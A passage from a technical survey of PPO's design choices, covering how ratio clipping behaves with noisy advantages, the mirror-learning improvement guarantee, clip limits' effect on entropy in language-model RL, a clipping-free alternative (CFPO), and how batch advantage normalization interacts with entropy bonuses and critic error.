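Suppose an action's advantage is $+3$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so its mean is $+1$. Inside the clip range, the expected surrogate has slope 1 with respect to the probability ratio, the same as for an action whose advantage is always $+1$. Above a ratio of 1.2, the $+3$ samples stop contributing to the slope but the $-1$ samples still do, so the slope is $-0.5$, compared with 0 for the action whose advantage is constant. At a ratio of 1.4, the expected surrogate is 1.1 for the noisy action and 1.2 for the constant one, even though both have the same mean advantage.

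In the two-route task with $p = 0.5$, route A has an advantage of $+0.05$ and route B has one of $-0.05$. When $p$ reaches 0.6, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, so both samples' gradients become zero. The surrogate is flat from there to $p = 1$, and every policy in that range maximizes it. If route A instead gives a reward of 3 or −1 with equal probability, its mean reward is still 1.0 and every policy has the same expected return as before. But route A's sampled advantages are now $+2.05$ and $-1.95$, and the surrogate falls with a slope of about $-0.98$ beyond $p = 0.6$, so only $p = 0.6$ maximizes it.

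This matters more when states share parameters, because an update that helps one state may push an action in another state out of its clip range. The strength of the gradient pulling that action back depends on the noise in its advantage estimates.

### Why the clip is not a trust region

TRPO's limit on KL divergence defines a trust region, a set of policies around the old one that the new policy may not leave. PPO has no such region because clipping limits, as Lee puts it, "the surrogate's incentive, not the probability ratio or KL divergence itself".

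Once a sample's probability ratio passes the clipping limit in the direction its advantage favors, its gradient is zero, so it does nothing to bring the policy back. Other samples can still move the shared parameters, and an optimizer with momentum can move the policy further even when the gradient is zero. Tan and colleagues note that PPO can step arbitrarily far beyond the region where gradients are nonzero, with no way to return.

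The clip can fail to keep the new policy close to the old one even with exact advantages, no shared states and perfect maximization. Suppose the actor in the two-route task takes route A with probability 0.9. The advantages are $+0.01$ for route A and $-0.09$ for route B. Route B reaches its lower limit when its probability drops from 0.1 to 0.08. But the ratio of route A can't exceed $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$, so route A never reaches its upper limit. The surrogate therefore keeps increasing with route A's probability $p$ and is largest at $p = 1$. Fully maximizing it would eliminate route B after a single batch. That happens to be the right decision in this task, but the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one would be infinite.

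In practice, PPO mostly avoids such jumps because it does not maximize the surrogate completely. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) points out that $N$ gradient steps with learning rate $\alpha$ can't move the parameters by more than $N\alpha c$ if each gradient is capped at length $c$. (Capping the gradient's length is a separate technique from clipping the ratio.) This limit applies to the parameters, though, and a small change in parameters can sometimes change the policy a lot.

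An experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests that the clip range is also not the best way to control how far the policy moves. They multiplied the total parameter change that PPO made on each batch by a tuned factor, which is 1 in ordinary PPO. With 64 seeds per task, this improved scores by 5 to 10% over a heavily tuned PPO baseline on the Brax and Jumanji benchmark suites, but not on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Increasing $\epsilon$ would also permit larger moves, but PPO would then keep relying on the batch after the policy had moved further from the one that collected it.

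### Rare actions get less room

Clipping the probability ratio limits the relative change in an action's probability that the surrogate rewards. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, the surrogate stops rewarding increases in a good action's probability at 0.012 if it started at 0.01, and at 0.6 if it started at 0.5. If the policy stops at the limit on each batch, the rare action needs 22 batches to get from 0.01 to 0.5, while an action that starts at 0.5 needs four to reach nearly 1.

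Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization*, argue that this can trap PPO in a bad policy. They analyze a task with a single decision and a simplified version of the algorithm. Each update samples one action, multiplies its probability by 1.2 if its reward was positive or by 0.8 if it was negative, and divides the difference equally among the other actions. The best action is then in competition with every other action that has a positive reward, and the more common ones gain more each time. Wang and colleagues prove that the expected probability of the best action keeps falling if

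$$|\mathcal{A}|\,\pi_0(\text{best})^2 < \sum_{\text{other positive}}\pi_0(a)^2 - \sum_{\text{negative}}\pi_0(a)^2,$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy.

The example has three actions with rewards of 1, 0.5 and −50 and initial probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The left side of the condition is 0.12 and the right side is 0.32, so the condition holds. The best action's expected probability drops to 0.176 after one update and to about 0.001 after six. In experiments on this example and on a version with continuous actions and random starting policies, about 30% of the trials ended in a local optimum.

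The problem is worse in this model than it would be with advantages. The model uses raw rewards, so the action worth 0.5 gains probability every time the agent samples it. With advantages, the same action has a positive advantage only while the −50 action is common enough to pull the average below 0.5. Once the −50 action is rare, the average lies between 0.5 and 1, and the 0.5 action has a negative advantage. An accurate critic would therefore let PPO move away from the 0.5 action, provided the agent still sampled the best action occasionally. Rare actions can also gain probability slowly without clipping. The plain update in the two-route task contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which makes progress slow when $p$ is small.

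To remedy this, Wang and colleagues propose giving each action its own clip range, set by how far its probability can move within a fixed KL divergence. Raising an action's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, a ratio of 1.2, uses a divergence of about 0.020. The same divergence would let an action with probability 0.01 rise to about 0.045, a ratio of 4.5. PPO's constant range clips both actions at the same ratio, so it is much stricter on rare actions than a KL limit would be.

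### The guarantee from mirror learning

PPO works well even though clipping neither enforces a trust region nor treats actions evenly. *Mirror Learning* (Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster, 2022) argues that PPO does not need to approximate TRPO, because the clipped update has its own improvement guarantee.

They rewrite the surrogate in each state as the new policy's average advantage minus a penalty they call the drift:

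$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,A^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s,a) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\max\big(0,\ [\rho-\text{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)]\,A^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

The drift is never negative. It is zero whenever all ratios are within the clip range, so its value and gradient are both zero at the old policy. These properties are enough for the proof.

1. The old policy has an average advantage of zero and a drift of zero, so its score is zero in every state.
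2. The policy that maximizes the surrogate therefore scores at least zero in every state. Its average advantage must be at least as large as its drift, which is not negative.
3. A policy whose actions are, on average, at least as good as the old policy's in every state has at least as high a return.
4. If training settled on a policy that was not optimal, some small change would increase the average advantage without causing any drift. That policy would not be the maximizer, which is a contradiction.

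The return therefore never falls from one batch to the next, and it converges to the best achievable return. The argument also holds for noisy advantages if the batch is infinitely large. For the action with advantages of $+3$ or $-1$, the noise raises the drift's slope from 1 to 1.5 past a ratio of 1.2, but the drift remains non-negative and flat at the old policy.

The proof requires exact advantages, a positive chance of sampling every state, and a complete maximization over all possible policies, whereas PPO uses a learned critic, finite batches and a limited number of steps on a neural network. *SeeUPO* (2026) uses mirror learning to prove that a clipped update with generalized advantage estimation converges, but it also has to assume a perfect value function.

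A more basic limit is that the theorem shows only that clipping does no lasting harm under ideal conditions, not that it helps. With exact advantages and complete maximization, one could drop the penalty and always choose the best action according to the critic. This is ordinary policy iteration, which also improves at every step and which Kuba and colleagues include as a special case. Clipping is used because real conditions are not ideal, and the evidence that it helps under those conditions is experimental. For instance, Schulman and colleagues found that removing the clip made average performance worse than a random policy's. The experiments in *Mirror Learning* don't show whether PPO's clipping helps, because they tested four other drifts, including one that was always zero, on three small tasks with one seed each.

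### Clipping the critic's loss

Some implementations apply the same idea to the critic. If $V_{\text{old}}(s)$ is the critic's prediction when the agent collected the batch, the usual form of the loss is

$$\max\Big\{\big(V_w(s)-y\big)^2,\ \big(V_{\text{old}}(s)+\text{clip}(V_w(s)-V_{\text{old}}(s),-\epsilon,\epsilon)-y\big)^2\Big\}.$$

This clip, unlike the one in the actor's loss, changes the critic's regression. Suppose the old prediction is 0.5, the target is 0.95 and $\epsilon = 0.2$. Once the prediction passes 0.7, the second term is larger and no longer depends on $w$, so the sample contributes no gradient. If the prediction instead moves away from the target, say to 0.2, the sample keeps its full gradient.

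The clipped value loss has the same fixed point for the critic as the ordinary squared error, because the two have the same gradient when the old prediction equals the mean target. Clipping does change how long the critic takes to reach that point. Probability ratios have no units, but values are in units of reward, so the same $\epsilon$ can be a loose limit in one task and a very tight one in another. A change of 0.2 is a large part of any value in the two-route task. In a game where returns are around 1,000, a critic that starts near zero and moves by 0.2 per batch would need about 5,000 batches to reach the right values, and the actor would meanwhile train on advantages computed from the wrong ones. Rescaling the returns reduces this problem, and shared network weights can move predictions past the limit, as they do with the actor's ratios.

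### Drift without any signal

If an action's advantages are pure noise, $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, there is no reason to prefer one policy over another. The slopes given earlier then average to zero inside the clip range, $-0.5$ above it and $+0.5$ below it, so the surrogate still pushes any ratio outside the range back toward it. Whether these pushes cancel depends on which actions they affect.

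*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines how clipping affects entropy in language models trained with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the model's final answer is correct. The standard algorithm for this training is GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no critic. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and uses each answer's reward minus the group's mean as the advantage of every token in that answer. Most versions also divide by the group's standard deviation, but Park and colleagues leave this out. A common problem in such training is entropy collapse, in which the model becomes almost deterministic and stops trying new approaches.

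Park and colleagues let the two limits differ, so the clip range runs from $1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ to $1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}$. Let

$$u(a) = -\log\pi(a|s) - H(s),$$

which is positive for tokens that are rarer than average and negative for common ones. For a small step of the natural policy gradient with step size $\eta$, they show that the entropy in state $s$ changes by approximately

$$\eta\,d(s)\Big\{\mathbb{E}[A\,u] + \mathbb{E}\big[A^-\,u\,;\ \rho<1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[A^+\,u\,;\ \rho>1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}\big]\Big\}.$$

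Each expectation is over tokens from the current policy, and the last two include only tokens that satisfy the condition after the semicolon. $A^+$ and $A^-$ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts of the advantage.

The first term describes how entropy changes without clipping: it rises when rare tokens earn positive advantages and falls when common tokens do. The second term comes from the lower limit, which stops the update from lowering a token's probability further once its ratio is too small. This keeps entropy higher if the token is rare. The third term comes from the upper limit, which stops the update from raising a token's probability further once its ratio is too large. This keeps entropy lower if the token is rare. Park and colleagues also derive a version with the same structure for the ordinary policy gradient.

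With random rewards, the advantages are independent of the tokens and symmetric around zero. The first term vanishes, and the change in entropy becomes

$$\eta\,d(s)\,\mathbb{E}[A^+]\,\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[u\,;\ \rho<1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[u\,;\ \rho>1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}\big]\Big\}.$$

Clipping acts somewhat like an entropy bonus, but its strength depends on the spread of the advantages, and it can raise or lower entropy depending on which clipping limit applies more often.

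The directions hold only if the affected tokens are rarer than average. In most contexts, a language model gives one token nearly all the probability. Suppose that token has 0.9 and ten others have 0.01 each. The common token's ratio can't exceed 1.11, so the upper limit of 1.2 can only affect the rare tokens, which have $u = 4.05$, compared with $-0.45$ for the common one. For a model with random initial weights, whose predictions are nearly uniform, Park and colleagues found that random rewards left entropy roughly constant.

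Their proof of the signs needs a stronger condition than this example suggests. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, one token must have a probability of at least about 0.987. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on grade-school math problems, 63% of the states the model visited had a token with probability above 0.99 at the start, and 86% did after 360 steps. The theorem therefore covers most states, but not the uncertain ones that account for much of the entropy. It also applies only to a single sampled step in the tabular case.

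The experiments are more general. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on random rewards with both limits at 0.2, the upper limit had the stronger effect and entropy fell. Tightening the lower limit raised entropy, and tightening the upper one reduced it. Park and colleagues then tested the mechanism on Qwen2.5-3B with a standard optimizer and true rewards. After one update, they copied the complete training state and made the second update with neither limit, one of them or both. The lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006, and the upper limit reduced it by about 0.0015. These changes are tiny, but each comes from a single update.

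Over longer training with true rewards, entropy fell even without an upper limit, because learning to avoid wrong answers also makes a model less random. The limits still affected what the model learned. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times with each setting and tested it on four sets of math problems, with 32 attempts per problem:

| Setting | Problems solved at least once | Average accuracy |
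|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7% | 38.0 ± 1.0% |
| No lower limit | 50.2 ± 4.7% | 35.6 ± 1.8% |
| No upper limit | 58.5 ± 2.6% | 38.2 ± 3.1% |

Removing the upper limit made the model solve more problems at least once but had little effect on its average accuracy. The same pattern appeared when a 3B model was trained with 15 different combinations of limits. Runs with higher entropy tended to solve more problems at least once, but entropy had no clear relationship with average accuracy.

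These results help explain a change that many developers had already adopted. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, raises the upper clipping limit but not the lower one, and its developers found that this reduced entropy collapse. The obvious rationale is that a higher limit lets the probabilities of rare tokens increase more. Park and colleagues add that the old upper limit was causing part of the collapse, and that adjusting the lower limit is another way to control entropy.

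### Can clipping explain gains from random rewards?

If clipping can move a policy when rewards are random, it might also change test scores. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported such a result. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable reward checks, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent set of competition problems.

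Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to the upper limit of the clip. Because this limit lets common tokens gain more probability than rare ones, training could favor whatever the model was already likely to write. For Qwen's math models, that was reasoning that resembles computer code, which happens to work well on these problems.

Another explanation is that the benchmark was in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark that was not in the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The memorization explanation is compatible with an effect of clipping, because training that makes a model more likely to give its most common answer will improve its score when that answer is usually right, as it would be for memorized problems.

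In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree with both accounts. They agree that clipping reduces entropy under random rewards, but argue that it provides no meaningful learning signal and that lower entropy alone does not improve performance. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen-Math can't explain. They derive an upper bound on how much clipping changes the surrogate, and this bound goes to zero as the step size does. But it is also inversely proportional to the smallest token probability, which is extremely small in a language model. Their experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the bound, which does not rule out a meaningful effect at practical step sizes.

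Park and colleagues' results support half of this position. They found that random rewards reduced entropy in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Shao and colleagues saw clear gains only in Qwen, so a fall in entropy can't be enough by itself to produce them. Park and colleagues still suggest that the fall in entropy is the main effect of training on random rewards, and that the training influences reasoning through it.

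It is also unclear whether random rewards improve reasoning at all. Chen and colleagues cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes damaged it, and who attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithms and evaluations. The studies used different models, prompts and clip settings, so *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open. There is good evidence that clipping can reduce entropy without any signal, but much weaker evidence that this accounts for a 21-point gain.

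### Replacing the clip with a smooth penalty

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, remove the clip and subtract a quadratic penalty instead. Their method, CFPO, takes its formula from an earlier algorithm for simulated control tasks:

$$\rho\hat A - \frac{|\hat A|}{2\epsilon}(\rho-1)^2.$$

For one sample, CFPO's objective is largest at a ratio of $1+\epsilon$ if the advantage is positive and $1-\epsilon$ if it is negative, the same points where PPO's surrogate becomes flat. Beyond those points, CFPO pulls the ratio back, while PPO's clipped surrogate has no gradient. For example, with an advantage of $+2$ and a ratio of 1.3, the slope is $-1$ for CFPO and 0 for PPO. CFPO's penalty and its slope are both zero at a ratio of 1, so the first step on each batch is still the ordinary policy gradient.

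CFPO is more sensitive to noise than the clip, though in a way that is easier to interpret. Averaging over samples of the same action puts the best ratio at

$$1 + \epsilon\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[X]}{\mathbb{E}|X|}.$$

Under CFPO's objective, the best probability ratio is 1.2 for an action whose advantage is always $+1$, but only 1.1 for an action whose advantage is equally likely to be $+3$ or $-1$. Under PPO's clipped objective, both actions reach their peak value at 1.2. CFPO therefore changes an action's probability less when its advantages have mixed signs, and not at all when their mean is zero.

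Çağatan and colleagues compared CFPO with GRPO on Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, making up to 16 passes over each batch. GRPO learned faster at first, but its training collapsed at 8 passes for the two smaller models and at 16 for the largest. CFPO broke down only at 16 passes for the 1.5B and 7B models, and remained stable for the 3B model. Accuracy on MATH500 was similar. On GSM8K, an easier set of math problems, the 1.5B and 7B models did worse with CFPO, apparently because they more often left answers incomplete or wrote in the wrong language.

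They also trained Llama3-8B using a reward model of human preferences, changing an existing setup only by replacing the clipped surrogate with CFPO. With the clip, answers grew longer as the reward rose. Win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, were similar, at 18.2% with the clip and 17.1% with CFPO. After correcting for answer length, they were 7.3% and 11.3%. The CFPO model also kept more of its earlier abilities, averaging 0.577 on six general benchmarks, compared with 0.531 for the clipped version and 0.603 before this training.

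Some of CFPO's benefit over clipping may come from taking smaller steps. Its penalty begins as soon as the ratio leaves 1, so an update with the same $\epsilon$ changes the policy less than it would with clipping. A clipped method with a smaller range or learning rate might close part of the gap. The benefit also depends on how much a developer reuses data, because CFPO and GRPO are the same algorithm when they take only one step on each complete batch.

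## What does normalizing advantages over a batch change?

Normalizing advantages makes the actor's update independent of the scale of the rewards. It also makes the strength of the entropy bonus depend on the spread of the advantages. That spread tends to shrink as the policy becomes more certain. If the rewards contain no noise, a typical entropy coefficient can no longer stop the policy from becoming deterministic.

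Before the actor's update, the code replaces every advantage estimate with

$$\tilde A_t = \frac{\hat A_t - \mu}{\sigma + 10^{-8}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the advantages in the batch or minibatch. The tiny constant prevents division by zero. Byun and Perrault (2024), in *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks*, list four popular libraries that do this by default, including Stable Baselines3 for control tasks and TRL for language models. The critic's target should still use the raw advantages, as it does in *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (2026), which trains a PPO agent to divide goods fairly.

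### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by the batch's standard deviation $\sigma$ scales every advantage by the same positive number, so it doesn't change an advantage's sign or the ratio at which PPO clips a sample. If there is no entropy bonus and the actor has its own network, only the step size changes. Even that effect is often small, because most PPO code uses the Adam optimizer, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its recent size and so nearly cancels any constant factor. $\sigma$ therefore matters mainly when it changes during training.

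An entropy bonus makes the division more important, because the code scales the advantages but not the entropy. Let $c$ be the entropy coefficient in the code. The actor's objective is then

$$\frac{A}{\sigma} + cH = \frac{1}{\sigma}\big(A + c\sigma H\big),$$

so the effective temperature, in units of reward, is $\tau = c\sigma$. With $c = 0.01$, it is 0.05 when $\sigma = 5$ and 0.0005 when $\sigma = 0.05$. In the two-route task, that is the difference between taking route A with probability 0.881 and taking it almost every time.

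The temperature can therefore change during training even when the entropy coefficient is constant. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, recorded $\sigma$ before normalization on simulated-robot tasks. Depending on the task, it either fell quickly and then leveled off or rose gradually. They interpret normalization as a step size that changes during training. In a run with an entropy bonus, the temperature would follow the same unplanned schedule as $\sigma$.

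### The actor ignores the reward scale but the critic does not

If a developer multiplies all rewards by ten and the critic learns the new values, the advantages and $\sigma$ both become ten times as large. The normalized advantages therefore stay the same, and so does the actor's update. Without normalization, the change would have the effect of dividing the temperature by ten.

If rewards are multiplied by ten, the critic's target becomes ten times as large and its squared error 100 times as large. If the actor and critic share a network, the critic's gradients then have much more influence on the shared weights. Even with separate networks, the critic may take longer to reach the new values, leaving the actor to learn from poor advantages until it does.

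This may explain why reward scaling still matters in code that normalizes advantages. Hsu and colleagues found that scaling rewards more than doubled PPO's average reward on three tasks with simulated walking and hopping robots. Dividing the rewards by a suitable constant worked as well as a more complicated scheme based on past returns. They suspect that scaling helps because it brings the rewards closer in size to the critic's initial predictions.

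*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large study of design choices, also suggests that scale matters more for the critic than for the actor. Normalizing advantages in each minibatch had little effect on performance. Normalizing the critic's values was crucial on two tasks, helped slightly on two and significantly hurt on one. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) uses normalization for both the actor and the critic. Its critic predicts a normalized value, which the algorithm converts back to units of reward using a running mean and standard deviation.

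Scaling all rewards by the same factor can still leave some prompts in a dataset with more variable returns than others. *EasyPPO* (2026) found that, when training a 9-billion-parameter language model, prompts with more variable returns produced larger critic gradients. Dividing the critic's loss by the standard deviation of the return at each point in the text greatly reduced this imbalance, which normalizing the actor's advantages would not have changed.

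### Two actions without noise

The feedback between $\sigma$ and the policy is easiest to see in a task with one state and two actions, whose rewards differ by $\Delta$. Let $p$ be the probability of the better action and $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log-odds, which the actor adjusts directly. The following derivation is new and unpublished, and it assumes an exact critic and a very large batch.

The advantages are $(1-p)\Delta$ for the better action and $-p\Delta$ for the worse one. Their mean is zero and their standard deviation is

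$$\sigma = \Delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

Without normalization, the expected update is $p(1-p)(\Delta - cz)$, and the actor stops at $z = \Delta/c$. With normalization, it is

$$p(1-p)\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma} - cz\right) = p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} - cz\right).$$

This is zero at a finite $z$ only if

$$z\sqrt{p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{c}.$$

The reward gap $\Delta$ cancels, so its size does not affect the actor's behavior. The left side has a maximum of about 0.663, at $p \approx 0.917$, so a solution exists only if $c$ is at least about 1.51, roughly 150 times the usual coefficient of 0.01.

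With a smaller coefficient, the bonus never catches up with the advantages. The table gives the two terms in the bracket for $c = 0.01$, with $\sigma$ calculated for $\Delta = 0.1$:

| Probability of the better action | $\sigma$ | Push toward it | Push back from the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.030 | 3.3 | 0.022 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 10.1 | 0.046 |
| 0.999 | 0.003 | 31.6 | 0.069 |

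Even a very large coefficient gives only limited protection. At $c = 2$, the actor has a stable fixed point at a probability of 0.765 and an unstable one at 0.986. If a run of large updates pushes the probability past 0.986, it continues toward 1.

Finite minibatches change this conclusion only in theory. Once the policy is nearly deterministic, most minibatches contain only the better action. The advantages in such a minibatch are all equal, so normalization sets them to zero and only the entropy bonus changes the policy. With minibatches of 64 and $c = 0.01$, this creates a fixed point at log-odds of about 800, where the worse action would never occur in practice.

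The two-route task behaves similarly. The zero advantages in its second state reduce $\sigma$ slightly, which raises the minimum coefficient to about 1.57. At $c = 0.1$, an unnormalized actor's probability of taking route A stops at 0.731, while a normalized actor's keeps moving toward 1. This increases the return because route A is better. But early errors in the critic may favor the wrong action, and the entropy bonus, which is meant to guard against this, weakens as the policy becomes more deterministic.

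### Noise brings the fixed point back

Now suppose the rewards for both actions include random noise with standard deviation $\nu$. The variance of the advantages becomes $p(1-p)\Delta^2 + \nu^2$, so $\sigma$ can't fall below $\nu$. The actor stops where

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\Delta^2 + \nu^2}} = cz.$$

The left side is now bounded above by $\Delta/\nu$ while the right side grows without limit, so there is always a solution. When the noise is much larger than the gap, the solution is close to $z = \Delta/(c\nu)$, and the effective temperature is about $c\nu$.

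With $\Delta = 0.1$ and $c = 0.01$, the better action ends up with probability 0.99995 if $\nu = 1$, 0.881 if $\nu = 5$ and 0.622 if $\nu = 20$. The expected rewards are the same in all three cases, and an unnormalized actor would reach 0.99995 in each. Normalization therefore moves the fixed point when there is an entropy bonus, and the size of the shift depends partly on noise unrelated to the choice between actions.

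In a longer task, the noise can come from the environment, the policy's later actions or the critic's errors. If the environment is deterministic and the critic is accurate, the noise comes mostly from the later actions. It shrinks as those actions become predictable, which brings the outcome closer to the noiseless case.

The nearest published argument is in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced DreamerV3, an agent that learns from episodes it simulates with its own model of the environment. The paper points out that normalizing advantages "puts a fixed amount of emphasis on maximizing returns over entropy", even when no reward is within reach. When rewards are sparse, normalization can amplify noise until the noise outweighs the entropy bonus and exploration stalls.

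DreamerV3 instead divides advantages by $\max(1, S)$, where $S$ is a running average of the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of returns. This scales down large rewards without ever scaling up small ones. In the two-action task with $\Delta = 0.1$ and no noise, the divisor is 1, so the fixed point goes back to $\Delta/c$. The drawback is that the actor again depends on the reward scale when rewards are small.

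### Subtracting the mean

Subtracting $\mu$ has much less effect on average. It acts like a constant baseline, which leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. With an exact critic and a large batch, the mean is already zero.

The critic is never exact, though, and subtracting the batch mean can change an advantage's sign. Suppose the actor in the two-route task takes each route half the time, so the true advantages are $+0.05$ for route A and $-0.05$ for route B. If the critic's prediction is 0.2 too low, the estimates are $+0.25$ and $+0.15$. In a batch with equal numbers of both routes, subtracting the mean of 0.2 restores the true values and corrects the sign for route B.

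But suppose the critic is exact at the start and 0.2 too low in the states that make up the other half of the batch. The mean advantage is then 0.1, and subtracting it changes the two start-state advantages to $-0.05$ and $-0.15$. Route A has a negative advantage although it is the better choice. The two advantages still differ by 0.1, so the first update is correct on average, but a minibatch that contains only route A will make that route less likely.

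The advantage's sign also determines which of PPO's two limits applies. With the wrong sign, the sample pulls route A's ratio down from 1.3, and at a ratio of 0.7 it can't push it back up. So subtracting the mean can affect later steps on a batch even though it is harmless in the first step.

Byun and Perrault counted how often normalization changed the sign of an advantage in PPO. It usually did so for more than 10% of samples in the MuJoCo robot tasks, and often for more than 5% in Atari games. If true advantages are normally distributed around zero, random variation in the batch mean would flip only about 4% of signs in a minibatch of 64 samples and less than 1% in a batch of 2,048. Rates above 10% suggest that the critic's average error was also substantial, or that many advantages were very close to zero.

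Those counts do not show how many of the sign changes were mistakes. Byun and Perrault treat sign changes as a source of noise and propose a loss that is more robust to noisy advantages, but some of the changes may have corrected the critic's errors. Normalization changes the sign only of advantages between zero and $\mu$, which are usually among the smallest in magnitude.

### Minibatch statistics

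An implementation can calculate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ once for the whole batch or separately for each minibatch. With separate statistics, a sample's normalized advantage depends on the other samples in its minibatch, so it changes each time PPO reshuffles the data for another pass.

Normalizing within each minibatch reduces the influence of rare, large outcomes. Suppose one sample in a batch of 2,048 has an advantage of 10 and the rest are about equally split between $+1$ and $-1$. Statistics from the whole batch give the unusual sample a normalized advantage of 9.8. In a minibatch of 64, it raises the standard deviation $\sigma$ from 1 to about 1.6, so its normalized advantage falls to 6.2. The other 63 samples also count for less than they would in a minibatch without it. Because $\sigma$ depends on the samples it divides, the average update points in a slightly different direction from the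 unnormalized one.

The bias from normalizing shrinks as the number of samples grows, because the batch mean and standard deviation become close to constant. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for language-model training without a critic, where it normalizes over batches of typically 1,024 or more. The same reasoning applies to PPO with a critic, but at the common minibatch size of 64 the mean and standard deviation are much further from constant.

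### When almost nothing is left to learn

As a policy approaches the best one it can represent, its true advantages shrink, and so does the unnormalized update. Normalization prevents this by scaling the advantage estimates in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. If those estimates are by then mostly critic error, the actor trains on that error at the same scale as it earlier trained on real advantages.

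In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with a critic and a PPO-style method. They used 1,460 math problems that the model could already solve, so a good method should have reached nearly full reward. With normalization, the largest normalized advantages grew as the model approached that level. This matches the two-action calculation, where the worse action's normalized advantage is $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, or about $-10$ at $p = 0.99$ and $-32$ at $p = 0.999$. A rare failure therefore has a large effect on the policy, whether the model made a mistake or the reward was wrong.

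Removing normalization gave about the same training reward and better results on AIME 2025, which was not in the training set. Qi and colleagues attribute the improvement to gentler updates once the model had nearly fitted the training problems. On a larger set of about 40,000 problems, the advantages grew less and removing normalization helped only modestly, probably because training was still far from finished. The paper's main comparisons, including those with 30-billion-parameter models, also changed the critic's output range, so they can't isolate the effect of normalization.

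Qi and colleagues recommend using raw advantages by default. Their experiments support this most strongly for long training on a small dataset. Early in training, stronger updates can be useful. In the two-action task without a bonus, the probability of the worse action eventually falls in proportion to $1/t$ with plain updates and $1/t^2$ with normalized ones, where $t$ is the number of updates.

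### One scale for several tasks

When a batch mixes tasks, dividing every advantage by the same $\sigma$ preserves their relative size across tasks. Suppose two tasks supply equal numbers of samples, with typical advantages of 10 in one and 0.1 in the other. The shared $\sigma$ is about 7.1, so the typical advantages become 1.4 and 0.014 after normalization, and the first task still has 100 times as much influence on shared parameters.

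The effective temperature, however, is now the same for both tasks. At $c = 0.01$ it is 0.071, which is negligible in the first task. In the second, an action that is better by 0.1 gets a probability of only 0.80. Adding a task with large rewards can therefore make the policy more random in another task whose rewards have not changed, even if the two share no parameters.

Whether to keep the relative sizes of advantages depends on what they mean. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) calculates a separate advantage for each part of a robot's reward, then divides them all by a shared scale. Scaling each part separately would discard the weights that the designer gave to different goals. Between separate tasks, however, differences in size may only reflect arbitrary units. *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic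 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) normalizes each task's advantages with that task's own mean and standard deviation, so that tasks with large advantages don't dominate.

Even within a task, pooling all the data can give the wrong scale. *GoLongRL* (2026), which trains language models on long documents, points out that the variance of rewards across prompts includes differences in difficulty. Those differences do not determine the size of the gradient, which depends on how much the rewards vary among answers to the same prompt. The method therefore averages the variances within prompts and takes the square root. An accurate critic would remove most of the difference in difficulty before normalization, but a poor one would leave some of it in $\sigma$. (Giving every prompt its own $\sigma$, as GRPO does, changes the weights of the prompts as well.)

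### Does normalization help in practice?

The practical argument for normalization is that rewards can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, and a developer would like to use the same learning rate and entropy coefficient for all of them. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether normalization makes PPO easier to tune. They trained agents on five simulated-robot tasks with 625 combinations of actor and critic step sizes, entropy coefficient and $\lambda$, repeating each run 200 times. The whole study covered several kinds of normalization and took more than 4.3 million runs.

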